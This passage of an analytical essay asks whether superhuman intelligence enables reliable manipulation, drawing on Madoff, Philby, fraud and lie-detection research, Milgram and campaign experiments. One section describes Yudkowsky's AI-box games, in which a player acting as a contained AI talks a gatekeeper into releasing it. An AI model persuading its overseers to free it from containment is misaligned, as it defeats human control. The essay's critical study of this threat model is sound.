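Markopolos repeatedly warned the SEC about Madoff from 2000 onwards. He was right, he understood the subject much better than many of the people he was writing to, and he gave them pages of evidence, but only Madoff's own confession convinced them. A large advantage in knowledge was therefore of little use to a persuader whose targets did not trust him, or did not understand what he was telling them.

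### A spy whose colleagues knew his family

The government memo about Project Alpha was meant to reassure officials that a secret American programme of psychic research was safe from hoaxes. It listed some sensible precautions, such as an on-site monitor, but also said that the programme's psychics had a long association with the researchers and "extremely high ethical standards." Colleagues of Kim Philby, the Soviet spy in British intelligence, could have vouched for him on the same grounds.

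Soviet intelligence recruited Philby in 1934, the year after he left Cambridge, and he joined MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, in 1940. Valentine Vivian, a senior MI6 officer, knew Philby's father and asked him over lunch about his son's communism at university. The father said it had been schoolboy nonsense. By 1944 Philby was running the MI6 section that worked against the Soviet Union.

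This position protected Philby more than lying could have. In 1945 Konstantin Volkov, a Soviet intelligence officer in Istanbul, offered to sell the British the names of Soviet agents, including one who headed a counter-intelligence section in London. MI6 gave the case to Philby, who warned Moscow and delayed his trip to Istanbul. By the time he arrived, the Soviets had removed Volkov. Philby's superiors might well have identified him from Volkov's evidence, but they never heard it because Philby was in charge of collecting it.

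Philby was able and charming, but the people around him were able too. James Angleton, who later ran counter-intelligence for the CIA, lunched with him regularly in Washington and suspected nothing. Philby had the advantage because Angleton did not know which side he was on and had been his friend for years.

The importance of friendship became clear after 1951, when two of Philby's fellow spies fled to Moscow. Officers of MI5, the domestic security service, interrogated him and became largely convinced of his guilt, but many of his friends at MI6 continued to defend him. There is no reason to think that MI5 had the cleverer staff, and both services knew the main facts against him. Philby had to leave his job, but in 1955 the Foreign Secretary, Harold Macmillan, told Parliament that he had no reason to conclude that Philby had betrayed his country. Philby fled to Moscow in 1963.

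Philby also had trouble convincing the Soviets, to whom he was loyal. During the war, analysts in Moscow suspected that he and the other Cambridge spies were British plants, partly because their material seemed too good to be true. He was equally intelligent in dealing with both sides, yet he had more trouble getting Moscow to believe the truth than getting London to believe his lies.

### The AI-box games

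Most of these deceivers began with a target who trusted them or wanted to believe them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has argued for decades that advanced AI could destroy humanity, devised a game in which the target expects manipulation from the start. He was responding to people who thought a dangerous AI would be harmless if its makers kept it on an isolated computer and let it communicate only by text. Yudkowsky thought it would talk somebody into releasing it, but the others replied that they would simply say no.

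In the AI-box game, one player plays the AI and the other plays the gatekeeper, who decides whether to release it. They talk by text for at least two hours. The gatekeeper may resist however he likes, even by being unreasonable or stepping out of character, but he must keep talking until the time is up. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly chooses to let the AI out, so tricking him into typing the words that release it does not count. The AI player may not offer real-world rewards. Afterwards the players announce the result but keep the conversation secret.

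Yudkowsky played the AI twice in 2002, for small sums of money, against people who had said they could not imagine any AI persuading them. Both let him out. Other people then offered him thousands of dollars if he could do the same to them. He played three more games on those terms, winning the first and losing the other two. He then stopped, saying he did not like the person he became when he started to lose. Others have tried since, with mixed results. A LessWrong member known as Tuxedage lost a game in early 2013 and reported two wins later that year.

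Defenders of the claim about superhuman manipulation take the wins as evidence that a resolution to refuse is poor protection against a superintelligent AI. The gatekeepers were confident, knew exactly what the other player wanted, and could have won by typing "no" for two hours, yet a human still persuaded some of them. A superintelligent AI would presumably be at least as good at this as Yudkowsky.

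The AI-box games give some reason to doubt people who say "I would just refuse." If we accept the reported results, at least three people predicted they would refuse, or bet money on it, and were wrong. The games are much weaker evidence that a boxed AI could persuade almost anyone, since Yudkowsky failed in two of his five games. Even if his five gatekeepers had been a random sample of people, three wins in five games would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to about 95%.

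The guards in the AI-box games were volunteers from a small circle of people interested enough in the subject to spend an evening on it, and some of them paid to take part, so they were far from a random sample. The rules also didn't let them stop listening, which was the defence that worked best in the models and one that a real guard could use by leaving the room.

The lack of real danger is a more serious problem. A gatekeeper who lost the high-stakes version gave up a good deal of money, but he knew that he was typing to a man and that nobody would die if he gave in. He might have been persuaded by a reason that an actual guard would not have, for example that a win for the AI would make other people take the danger seriously. Sceptics point out that prisons are a real version of the experiment, in which people of ordinary human intelligence have years to talk to their guards and very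 rarely talk their way out.

The transcripts might settle some of this, but Yudkowsky has refused to release them. He has said that he used no special trick and won "the hard way", and he told people who wanted to know more to respect the unknown unknowns. There is a reasonable case for secrecy, because many readers of a transcript would decide that the winning argument would never have worked on them, and would learn nothing about the arguments that might. But without the transcripts, outsiders can't tell whether the gatekeepers gave in to reasoning, emotional pressure or an appeal to the good of the cause, so they can't say whether the wins involved manipulation at all. They also have to trust that the gatekeepers really tried. When computer-security researchers discover a surprising way to break into a machine, they normally publish enough detail for critics to try the attack themselves.

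### What a collection of cases can establish

A single good case can refute a universal claim. Project Alpha shows that scientific training does not make people immune to deception, and Greenspan's losses show that expert knowledge of gullibility does not either. Well-documented cases can also show how the deception worked. In the four main historical cases, the deceivers had a narrow advantage. They knew something about tags, cardboard, trades or loyalties that the target did not, and someone who could have checked it did not.

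These cases don't show how often deception succeeds. People rarely write books about a fraudster whose first ten prospects hung up on him, or an applicant whom an intelligence service rejected because something about him seemed wrong. If only the successes become known, a reader who collected fifty cases would find fifty successes, whether the true success rate was 1% or 90%.

The record also leaves out deceptions that nobody has discovered. All the deceivers described here confessed or were found out. If the most capable deceivers are the least likely to be caught, the famous cases include too few of them and make deceivers look less intelligent than they are.

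For this reason the cases weaken the second step of the inference less than they appear to. They show that a deceiver doesn't need to be more intelligent than his target, but they don't rule out that intelligence helps him. If 20% of 100 brilliant fraudsters succeed, and 2% of 2,000 ordinary ones do, there will be 20 brilliant successes and 40 ordinary ones. Two-thirds of the successful fraudsters will be ordinary, even though brilliance makes success ten times as likely.

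To find the two success rates in that example, a researcher would also have to count the failures. The record of targets is incomplete in the same way. Conan Doyle and Greenspan are memorable partly because people expect such men to know better, and a list of eminent victims doesn't show how many equally eminent people received a similar approach and declined. Fraud surveys and lie-detection experiments are better suited to that question because they also include people who were not fooled.

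## Does intelligence protect people from deception?

Most people would guess that intelligent people are harder to deceive. If so, deception should get easier as the capability gap widens, whether the persuader becomes more capable or the target less capable. Researchers know a fair amount about targets, because they can easily test people's intelligence or financial knowledge and compare those who were deceived with those who were not. They know much less about deceivers, because few volunteer to be tested.

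### Taking in a message and resisting it

In 1968 the psychologist William McGuire pointed out that a target's intelligence should affect persuasion in two opposite ways. A message changes someone's mind only if she takes it in, by paying attention and understanding it, and then yields to it. The chance that it persuades her is therefore the chance that she takes it in multiplied by the chance that she then yields. An intelligent person is better at following a complicated argument but also better at finding its flaws.

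Suppose a salesman gives a complicated talk about a pension to three groups of people, with these invented results:

| Ability of the group | Take in the talk | Yield, if they take it in | Persuaded overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| Middle | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| High | 90% | 30% | 27% |

The middle group is the easiest to persuade, because its members understand enough of the talk to find it attractive but not enough to see through it. This is true only when the talk is hard to follow. If the salesman simplifies it until everyone understands, only the yielding column matters, and he persuades 80% of the low group, 60% of the middle group and 30% of the high group. Being slow to understand therefore gives people little protection from a persuader who explains things well.

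In a 1992 meta-analysis of earlier experiments, Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood found that people of lower intelligence were easier to influence than people of higher intelligence, which counts against a general peak in the middle. They did find a peak for self-esteem, where people with moderate levels changed their minds more than those with low or high levels. The result for intelligence may only mean that most laboratory messages are easy to follow, in which case McGuire's two steps could still be right. Either way, it supports the common-sense view that intelligence gives some protection on average.

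Knowledge of the subject gives a different kind of protection. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, argue that people who can recall little about a topic find it hard to test an argument, so they tend to go by superficial cues such as who is speaking. A brilliant surgeon listening to a pitch about shipping futures could probably learn the subject in a month, but if she has to decide that afternoon, she may rely on the salesman's good suit and his office in the City.

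### Which people fall for which fraud

In the Consumer Fraud Research Group's *Investor Fraud Study* (2006), victims of investment fraud answered more questions about finance correctly than non-victims did, although the researchers had expected them to know less about investing. The telephone survey covered 150 randomly selected Americans over 45 and 165 people who had lost at least $1,000 to investment or lottery fraud. Everyone answered eight questions, such as what happens to bond prices when interest rates rise. The investment-fraud victims got 57.75% right, compared with 41.00% for the non-victims and 31.53% for the lottery-fraud victims. About 69% of the investment-fraud victims had a college degree, compared with 37% of the non-victims.

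One explanation is that investment fraudsters target people with money to invest, who tend to know something about investing. To account for this, the researchers compared the victims with 73 non-victims whose income, education and use of financial advisers suggested they were active investors. This group averaged 48.29%, still below the victims, although the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The victims were not a random sample, and some may have learned about finance after losing their money. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that financial knowledge makes people easier to defraud, but it does suggest that such knowledge offers little protection.

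The eight questions dealt with ordinary loans and investments, and none covered how to recognise fraud. The researchers thought this was the most likely reason for their result, since someone can understand bonds without knowing how con artists work. They also described a tactic they call the "expert snare", in which the fraudster praises the target's expertise. A target who has accepted praise for his knowledge of the oil market may not want to ask basic questions, such as where the well is.

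The same team analysed 128 transcripts of fraudsters' sales calls to investigators posing as elderly customers. They counted 1,103 attempts at influence, between eight and nine per call, and found that fraudsters adapted the pitch to the target. They might offer a lottery prize to a lonely widow and an investment to a self-reliant man who followed the markets. A fraudster who can adapt in this way does not need an ignorant target, because he can exploit the target's confidence.

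DeLiema (2018) argues that researchers should separate types of fraud because the victims differ so much. She and her colleagues measured possible risk factors in 1,220 older Americans in 2010, then used a later survey to see who had reported fraud. Wealthier people were more likely to report investment fraud, while people with depression or less housing wealth were more likely to report prize and lottery fraud. Financial literacy did not significantly predict either type. Because the researchers measured literacy beforehand, victims could not have distorted this result by studying finance after the fraud.

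Other evidence does show a benefit from financial knowledge. In 2019 the American brokerage regulator FINRA reported that, in a study of people whom scammers had approached, those with low financial literacy were more likely to lose money, as were socially isolated people. This need not contradict the earlier evidence, because the chance of losing money to a fraudster is the chance of coming into contact with one multiplied by the chance of then paying, much as in McGuire's account. Knowing about investments could bring someone more contact with investment fraudsters while making her less likely to pay any one of them.

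Contact with fraudsters depends heavily on habits that have little to do with intelligence. Hanging up the phone, for example, doesn't take much intelligence, and it works equally well however clever the fraudster is. InvestmentNews' *Loneliness, risk-taking makes older Americans prime fraud targets, Finra says* (2025) reports on a survey of 905 people whom the US Postal Inspection Service had identified as fraud victims. Those who answered calls from unknown numbers or entered sweepstakes had experienced more frauds. The 2006 survey accidentally produced similar evidence when researchers phoned people to take part, as 78.1% of the non-victims refused, compared with 50.2% of the investment-fraud victims.

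What people want matters too. In a survey by AARP, the American organisation for older people, 60% of investment-fraud victims agreed that acquiring money is among life's most important achievements, compared with 41% of general investors.

Victims are hard to identify in all these surveys. In the 2006 study, everyone on the victim list had verifiably lost money, but only 20% to 60% admitted it, depending on the wording of the question. Surveys that rely on self-reports therefore count many victims as non-victims. If intelligent people are more embarrassed about being fooled, or less likely to have noticed, such surveys will make intelligence look more protective than it is. ThinkAdvisor's *Financial Literacy Key to Spotting Fraud* (2026) reports that survey respondents with higher financial literacy were more likely to mention nearly every type of fraud. But awareness is an imperfect measure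 of resistance, because a person can name a type of fraud and still fall for it.

The clearest evidence that mental ability protects people from deception comes from people who are losing it. In 2019 Patricia Boyle and colleagues reported on 935 older people without dementia who had filled in a short questionnaire about scams. It asked, for example, whether they had difficulty ending a call from a telemarketer. Over about the next six years, those who had shown less awareness of scams were more likely to develop Alzheimer's disease. Vulnerability to fraud may therefore be an early symptom that appears before a doctor would notice the decline. Someone who has brushed off such callers for decades may become vulnerable to them even if the callers are no more skilled than before.

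### Overconfidence and one-sided reasoning

Intelligence could also make a target easier to deceive, if it left her too confident to check what she was told or too good at defending what she already wanted to believe. Psychologists have looked for both effects.

The bias blind spot is the tendency to see more bias in other people than in oneself. In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich described several common biases to participants and asked how prone they, and the average person, were to each one. Participants who scored higher on measures of thinking ability, including self-reported college admission scores, had larger blind spots. This result concerns people's opinions of their own bias, so some popular accounts were wrong to conclude from it that clever people are more biased than others.

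*Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with a proper test of cognitive ability. In two experiments with 1,057 people in total, the correlation between ability and the size of the blind spot was 0.20 both times, so ability accounted for about 4% of the variation. The second experiment also measured six actual biases. More able participants were less prone to three of them, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls someone's estimate towards it. Ability made no significant difference to the other three.

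Intelligent people therefore seem to be at least as good as others at avoiding these errors, and slightly more inclined to think themselves above average. The second tendency is uncertain because researchers usually introduce each bias by telling participants that people in general show it. This gives participants a good reason to rate the average person as biased, but no specific information about themselves. Mandel and colleagues found more support for this explanation than for the two others they tested. Nobody tried to deceive the participants in these experiments, so the idea that a blind spot makes people more gullible is only a reasonable guess.

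The other suggestion, that clever people are better at reasoning their way to a convenient conclusion, would be more troubling. Suppose that 200 of the 300 patients who used a skin cream got better, as did 80 of the 100 who did not. The recovery rate was lower with the cream (67%) than without it (80%), but a hasty reader might see that 200 is more than 80 and decide that the cream works. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues gave people a problem of this kind. Those who were good with numbers did much better than others when the data concerned a skin cream. When the same data concerned a ban on guns, answers split along political lines, and the split was no smaller among those who were good with numbers.

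Kahan's team took this as a sign that people use their ability with numbers selectively, calculating carefully only when the easy answer is unwelcome. If that were so, a persuader could exploit a target's intelligence by presenting a false claim as good news for her side, and the cleverest partisans would be the easiest to mislead.

Later studies have mostly failed to find this. *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* found that politics biased people's reasoning in general, but did not find that it biased numerate people more. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists five other studies that did not find the effect. In emails that the statistician Andrew Gelman published, Kahan objected to one claim of a failed replication because the study differed from his own in sample size and in the spread of participants' numerical ability and political views (Gelman, 2018, under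 the heading "Dan Kahan tells this story").

His objection has less force against a later test. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) tested a large, representative sample of Americans on five contentious issues. People read the data more accurately when the right answer suited their politics, but those who were better with numbers were more accurate whether it suited them or not. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* likewise found that numerate people showed less bias overall, and that their attitudes did not distort their judgement more than other people's did. A persuader can probably still gain something by appealing to a target's politics, but on this evidence the appeal works no better on clever people than on others.

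### Telling when someone is lying

Even intelligent, well-informed people often have only a speaker's face, voice and words to judge by. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo published an analysis of studies in which more than 24,000 people judged whether strangers were lying. People were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies, because they were inclined to believe what they heard.

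The inclination to believe what people say is sensible in ordinary life, where most statements are true. Someone who suspected a lie in every remark about the weather or the bus timetable would be wrong more often than someone who believed everything. But the same inclination usually gives liars an initial advantage that doesn't depend on their skill.

Bond and DePaulo found in 2008 that people differ very little in their ability to detect lies. After they removed the variation due to chance, the standard deviation in that ability was less than one percentage point. Someone two standard deviations above average, which is better than about 97% of people, would therefore catch at most two more lies in every hundred than the average person. So intelligence can hardly make someone a good judge of liars in this setting.

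Liars differed much more than judges did. Some people seemed honest whether they were lying or telling the truth, and others seemed dishonest either way. Of the individual differences that Bond and DePaulo compared, the liar's credibility had the most effect on the judge's verdict. This gives some support to the idea that the persuader's qualities matter more than the target's, but seeming honest is different from being intelligent. People who seem honest benefit from it even when they are telling the truth, so it may involve no skill.

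These results apply to people who judge strangers unaided and on the spot. The judges could not ask for documents, call a third party or wait a week to see what happened, and intelligent people might well be better at those things. The analyst who saw through Madoff did so by checking figures. If intelligence mostly helps a target check claims, it protects her only when she has time, access to records and some reason to be suspicious. A persuader who can deny her these things removes much of her advantage.

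### Whether clever people deceive better

In 2013, Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues pooled studies that had measured both intelligence and three personality traits: narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, which is the disposition to manipulate others for one's own ends. They found practically no relationship between general intelligence and any of the three. Clever people are therefore about as likely as others to want to manipulate someone, but this is little evidence of how well they would do it.

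Gordon Wright, Christopher Berry and Geoffrey Bird measured skill more directly in 2012. About fifty adults played a competitive game in which they took turns telling the others truths and lies about their opinions. Players who were good at spotting lies also tended to be good at telling them, but the study found no relationship between either skill and measured intelligence. With so few people, it would probably have missed a small or moderate one. Its results are compatible, for example, with a true correlation of 0.2 between intelligence and skill at lying.

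There is better evidence that intelligent people are good at making things up. In two 2021 studies with 1,017 participants, Martin Turpin and colleagues asked people to write explanations of concepts, some of which did not exist. Other people rated how convincing the explanations were. More intelligent participants produced more convincing nonsense, and readers also judged them more intelligent.

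The two tasks differ in ways that may explain the different results. Wright's players stated simple opinions face to face, where much depends on manner, and a clever liar had little to invent. Turpin's participants had to write something coherent. A persuader's intelligence probably matters more when he has to keep many details consistent in a long, complicated deception, or when the target can judge him only by his text. But writing a plausible paragraph about an imaginary theory is very different from persuading someone to act on it against her interests. None of these studies tested a deceiver with a very large advantage over adult targets.

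### Three-year-olds and adults

The widest capability gap that psychologists routinely study in people is between adults and small children. In 2010 Vikram Jaswal and colleagues hid a sticker in one of two places while three-year-olds watched, unable to see which. An adult then told some of the children the wrong place. They looked there and found nothing, but they kept believing her when she misled them again in later rounds.

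Other children in the experiment got the same false information from an arrow, which the adult put on the empty place without saying where the sticker was. These children also looked in the wrong place at first, but they soon learned to look in the other one. The children who were told where the sticker was did not learn this, although they were the same age and had the same evidence that the same adult was misleading them. In a second study, children who could see the deceptive speaker were more likely to believe her than children who could only hear her. Three-year-olds seem to be particularly inclined to believe what people tell them, and not just generally unable to cope with cleverer opponents.

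Epistemic vigilance, the checking of claims and of the people who make them, develops during early childhood. In a 2009 paper, Olivier Mascaro and Dan Sperber found that three-year-olds preferred to believe a kind speaker over a mean one. Children did not understand that what a known liar told them was false until they were about four. At around the same age, they began to see through a speaker who they knew wanted to trick them, and they kept improving at this until they were about six.

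The simplest tricks work less reliably on five-year-olds than on three-year-olds, even though adults are vastly more capable than both and the gap in capability narrows very little in those two years. By five, children have learned that people sometimes say false things on purpose. An adult can still fool them with a better trick, but this specific defence protects them against simple deception more than the small change in the gap would suggest. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the size of the gap decides the outcome.

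Adults may have gaps in their defences that are as obvious to a superhuman persuader as the three-year-old's are to us, and these experiments don't rule that out. But they do show that a much more capable persuader succeeds by exploiting particular weaknesses, so the argument that a superhuman persuader would succeed depends on adults having weaknesses it could exploit.

The experiments also tested belief about a fact that the child could not check beforehand and had no reason to dispute. It is harder to make a small child do something she does not want to, such as put on her shoes.

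### Why scammers write implausible letters

Fraudsters avoid much of this difficulty by letting targets select themselves. Many people have had an email from a supposed Nigerian official who needs help to move a fortune out of the country. The story is very well known, and a competent scammer could presumably invent a better one. In 2012 Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, published an explanation of why scammers might still prefer this one.

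Sending a million emails costs almost nothing, but answering the replies takes work. The scammer may spend days writing to someone who eventually becomes suspicious and stops, so he wants replies only from people who are likely to pay. An absurd letter puts off nearly everyone else before he has spent any time on them.

Suppose that a million people receive the letter and that 100 of them could eventually be brought to pay. Each victim pays $2,000, and each reply takes $20 worth of the scammer's time. These invented figures show what might happen with two different letters:

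| | Plausible letter | Absurd letter |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 10,000 | 500 |
| Victims among those who reply | 80 | 50 |
| Income from victims | $160,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of handling replies | $200,000 | $10,000 |
| Profit or loss | $40,000 loss | $90,000 profit |
| Share of repliers who pay | 0.8% | 10% |
| Share of recipients who pay | 0.008% | 0.005% |

The absurd letter deceives fewer people but makes far more money. In Herley's model, the rarer the potential victims are, the more selective the scammer has to be about whom he pursues. If each reply cost only $1 to handle, however, the plausible letter would earn more than the absurd one, $150,000 compared with $99,500.

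A crude scam is therefore poor evidence that the scammer is stupid or could not write a better letter. It may also be weak evidence of his victims' general intelligence, because they are the people who had not heard of this scam, badly needed the money, or read the email when they were ill or drunk.

The last two rows of the table matter most for the claim about reliable manipulation. For a person picked at random from the million recipients, the chance of falling for the absurd letter was one in 20,000. With the plausible letter, it would have been one in 12,500. Someone who saw only the scammer's correspondence might think he was far more persuasive than this, because one in ten of the people he corresponded with handed over $2,000.

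A scammer who had to get money from one named person could instead research her, write to her about her own affairs and spend months on the attempt. Madoff no doubt thought his most important clients were worth that much effort. The scammer might do much better than one in 12,500, but we can't tell how much better from his record with people who answered the absurd letter.

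## Experiments between people and the conditions that change the outcome

Election campaigns show how well persuaders do with people who never asked to hear from them. Campaigns choose voters from a list, spend heavily to persuade them, and sometimes let researchers set aside a randomly chosen part of the list for comparison.

### What campaigns achieve

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) analysed 40 existing field experiments and nine of their own. Their best estimate of the effect of letters, phone calls and doorstep visits on Americans' choice of candidate in a general election is zero. The earlier experiments suggest that contact in the last two months of a campaign persuades about one voter in 800, or about one in 175 on the most optimistic estimate.

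The canvassers in the new experiments were competent. They worked for Working America, an organisation that had developed its doorstep scripts over several elections. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary, they raised support for their candidate by about 11 percentage points. In late August 2016, they also raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio, but the effect had disappeared by election day. When they repeated the programme in the autumn, it had no measurable effect on that race.

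Kalla and Broockman attribute the difference to the other information voters had. In a general election, each candidate has a party label, which decides most people's vote, and by October voters have heard the arguments from both sides. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, so the label doesn't help voters choose. Ballot measures, such as a proposed tax, have no party labels, and campaign contact moved those results by 3.2 points on average. The same skilled persuaders could therefore gain 11 points in one election and nothing in another.

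Campaigns do better if they can find persuadable voters. Early in the 2016 campaign, Working America ran experiments to learn which kinds of people its canvassers could persuade, and then concentrated on them. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) reports that in one state this produced an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race. In their longer paper, Kalla and Broockman are cautious about such gains because the follow-up studies did not assign conversations at random.

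These experiments measure the effect of one additional contact, usually a letter or a few minutes of conversation, not of a whole campaign or a year of friendship. They also involve a request that many people tie to their identity, so a voter who would never support the other party might still buy a bad insurance policy from the same canvasser.

### Longer conversations

Deep canvassing is a slower method, in which the canvasser asks about the voter's own experiences, listens without criticising, and tells a story of his own. The Assembly recounts how a celebrated early study of the method claimed that a 20-minute conversation with a gay canvasser changed people's attitudes for at least nine months. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, then graduate students, tried to build on the study, could not reproduce it, and found signs that the data were fraudulent. They then ran their own experiment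 in Miami on attitudes to transgender people. Conversations of about ten minutes reduced prejudice, and the effect was still present three months later.

In 2018 canvassers in Tennessee and California tried the method on attitudes to unauthorised immigrants, reaching 2,374 people at their doors. With some people, they used only the usual arguments and corrected common misconceptions. With others, they also asked about a time when someone had shown the person compassion, and exchanged stories about immigrants they knew. The arguments alone had no detectable effect. When the conversations included stories, people strongly supported 33% of pro-immigrant policies on average, compared with 29% among people who had talked to a canvasser about something else. Some effect remained after three to six months. The conversations with stories also lasted about 11 minutes instead of five, so the extra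 time may have helped.

An effect that lasts for months is unusual in this field, but a gain of four points still leaves most people's views unchanged. The effect may also depend on nobody arguing the other side. *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?*, a 2025 experiment on prison policy, found that the conversations had an effect a week later, but that it held up less well against an opposing message and over six months.

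*Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations* combined eight experiments and found that canvassers were about equally persuasive whether or not they shared the voter's race, gender or age.

### How many people join a cult

The sociologist Eileen Barker studied a far more demanding request. In the 1970s the Unification Church, whose members the press called Moonies, had a reputation for brainwashing educated young people. One member Barker met had a good history degree from Cambridge. Converts gave up their careers to sell flowers on the street, and might agree to marry someone they had never met. Parents sometimes paid tens of thousands of pounds to have their adult children kidnapped and "deprogrammed".

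In *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower*, Barker (2011) describes following more than a thousand people who attended the church's residential workshops in the London area in 1979. Ninety per cent did not join, and most of those who did left voluntarily within two years. A review of her 1984 book in The Spectator (1984) reports that 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later. It adds that the hosts never left guests alone and showered them with compliments.

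American workshops had similar results. *Psychological induction into the large-group* (Galanter, 1980) reports that 71% of guests left after the first two days and 9% eventually joined. Those who joined had weaker personal ties outside the group than those who stayed for a while and then left.

Barker was clearly right to conclude that the church's techniques were neither irresistible nor irreversible. Her critics reply that 4% is a remarkable yield from a short workshop, given what the church was asking for. They have a point, since few salesmen could get one stranger in 25 to give up a career, but everyone at the workshop had already agreed to attend. If one in 50 of the people recruiters stopped in the street had agreed to come (an invented figure), the church would have gained about one lasting member for every 1,250 people it approached, so a recruiter told to convert a particular passer-by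 would nearly always have failed.

### Are people hard to move?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier (2017) reviews propaganda, advertising, political campaigns and religious missions, and argues that they mostly fail to change minds. He thinks people are especially unlikely to accept beliefs that would leave them worse off. When they do accept a false claim, it is usually because it fits what they already believed. Harkness (2020) reports that he also claims people make more mistakes by distrusting what is true than by trusting what is false.

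His explanation is epistemic vigilance, which he, Dan Sperber and five colleagues described in a 2010 paper. People depend on what others tell them, but speakers often gain by misleading their listeners. If listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them until listening was no longer worth it. Sperber and his colleagues therefore expect people to have evolved ways to check both the source and the content of a claim. Listeners judge whether the speaker knows what he is talking about and wishes them well. They also compare the claim with what they already believe and, if the two conflict, look at the arguments for it.

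All of this is possible without constant suspicion. The 2010 paper compares it to walking down a crowded street, where people trust one another to keep out of the way but still notice when someone veers towards them.

The best reply to Mercier, Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of his *Not Born Yesterday*, accepts nearly all of this. It agrees that people are not gullible by nature, but points out that a deceiver can work with beliefs and wishes the target already has. Its example is a story Mercier tells about himself. When he was a student, a respectable-looking man told him that he was a doctor, had lost his wallet and urgently needed money for a cab. Mercier gave him twenty euros. Lending the money would have been reasonable if the man had been a doctor, and calling him a liar to his face would have been embarrassing. The fraudster needed only a business card because he could rely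 on the views about doctors and politeness that Mercier already held.

A manipulator can make a harmful act look like a way for his target to get what she wants, so he rarely has to persuade her to act against her interests as she sees them. Madoff's clients, for example, already wanted a safe place for their retirement savings, and his fund looked like one.

The reply explains well how deception succeeds, but it gives less support to the claim that a persuader can get any result he likes. If he depends on what the target already believes and wants, he can get only the results that those beliefs and wishes allow. A more capable persuader would presumably find more beliefs and wishes he could use. We cannot tell how many an ordinary person has from the record of failed advertisements and sermons, because most advertisers and preachers know almost nothing about the individuals they address.

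### Obedience in Milgram's laboratory

In 1961 and 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran a series of experiments in which the persuader stayed much the same while the situation changed. A man who had answered an advertisement for a study of memory played the "teacher". An experimenter told him to give another man, the "learner", an electric shock for every wrong answer, and to increase the voltage each time, up to 450 volts. The learner was an accomplice and received no shocks. When the teacher hesitated, the experimenter could use four set prompts. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority* gives the last as "You have no other choice, you must go on."

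Milgram tried 23 versions. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, went back to his original data sheets and counted how many teachers reached 450 volts in each. These are some of their figures:

| Version | Teachers who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else gives the shocks while the participant reads the questions | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Learner complains of heart trouble | 26 of 40 (65%) |
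| Standard version, with the learner crying out in the next room | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Experimenter leaves, and the teacher can reach him only by telephone | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Two experimenters disagree about whether to continue | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Learner is the teacher's friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Two other teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Teacher chooses the voltage himself | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

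The standard result is famous because it was about 500 times the rate that psychiatrists had predicted, but the range of results matters more here. The experimenter's intelligence and status as a scientist stayed the same, yet nearly everyone or hardly anyone continued to the end, depending on who else was in the room and what they did.

Obedience fell by nearly two-thirds when the experimenter left and gave his instructions by telephone. Milgram reported that some teachers gave weaker shocks than they were supposed to while telling the experimenter that they were obeying, so a persuader who cannot see his target may not know that he has failed.

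Dissent had an even larger effect. When two other teachers, who were really Milgram's accomplices, refused to continue, nine out of ten participants refused as well. A second experimenter who wanted to stop had much the same effect. (The figure of 4 in 20 comes from the second part of that session, since the first part ended at 150 volts and gave nobody the chance to go further.)

The effect of authority is harder to interpret. Explicit instructions mattered a great deal, since hardly anyone went up to 450 volts when participants chose the voltage themselves. Prestige may have mattered less than textbooks suggest. When Milgram moved the study from Yale to a shabby office in Bridgeport, 19 of 40 participants obeyed. Haslam and colleagues found no significant effect of the setting after allowing for other differences between the versions. When an apparent member of the public gave the orders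 in the experimenter's place, 11 of 20 still obeyed.

Later researchers have found serious faults in the studies. Recordings show that the experimenter often went well beyond his four prompts, so some teachers faced much more pressure than Milgram's published account suggests. Many participants also suspected that the shocks were fake. In a 2019 reanalysis, Gina Perry, who co-wrote *Meta-Milgram*, and three colleagues found that participants who believed the learner was really in pain were less likely to obey. The obedience rate among people who fully believed the shocks were real may therefore have been lower than 62.5%.

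A partial replication suggests that Milgram's basic result can be reproduced. In 2009 Jerry Burger repeated the experiment but stopped it at 150 volts to spare the participants. At that point 70% were prepared to continue, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's version.

Psychologists also disagree about why people obeyed. Alex Haslam, whose work the University of Queensland (2014) describes, argues that the teachers thought they were contributing to something worthwhile, rather than following orders blindly. Burger and his colleagues found that nobody in the replication continued after the fourth prompt, the only one that is plainly an order. If Alex Haslam is right, the experimenter succeeded mainly by giving people a good but false reason to do as he asked, which is closer to what Mercier's fake doctor did than to simple command.

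### Keeping the target away from other people

Two studies of nurses suggest how much a second opinion helps people resist manipulation. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues had a man telephone 22 nurses on their wards, one at a time. He claimed to be a doctor they did not know and told them to give a patient 20 milligrams of an unfamiliar drug. The label listed a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams, and hospital rules did not allow telephone orders. Twenty-one nurses were on their way to give the drug, which was harmless, when an observer stopped them.

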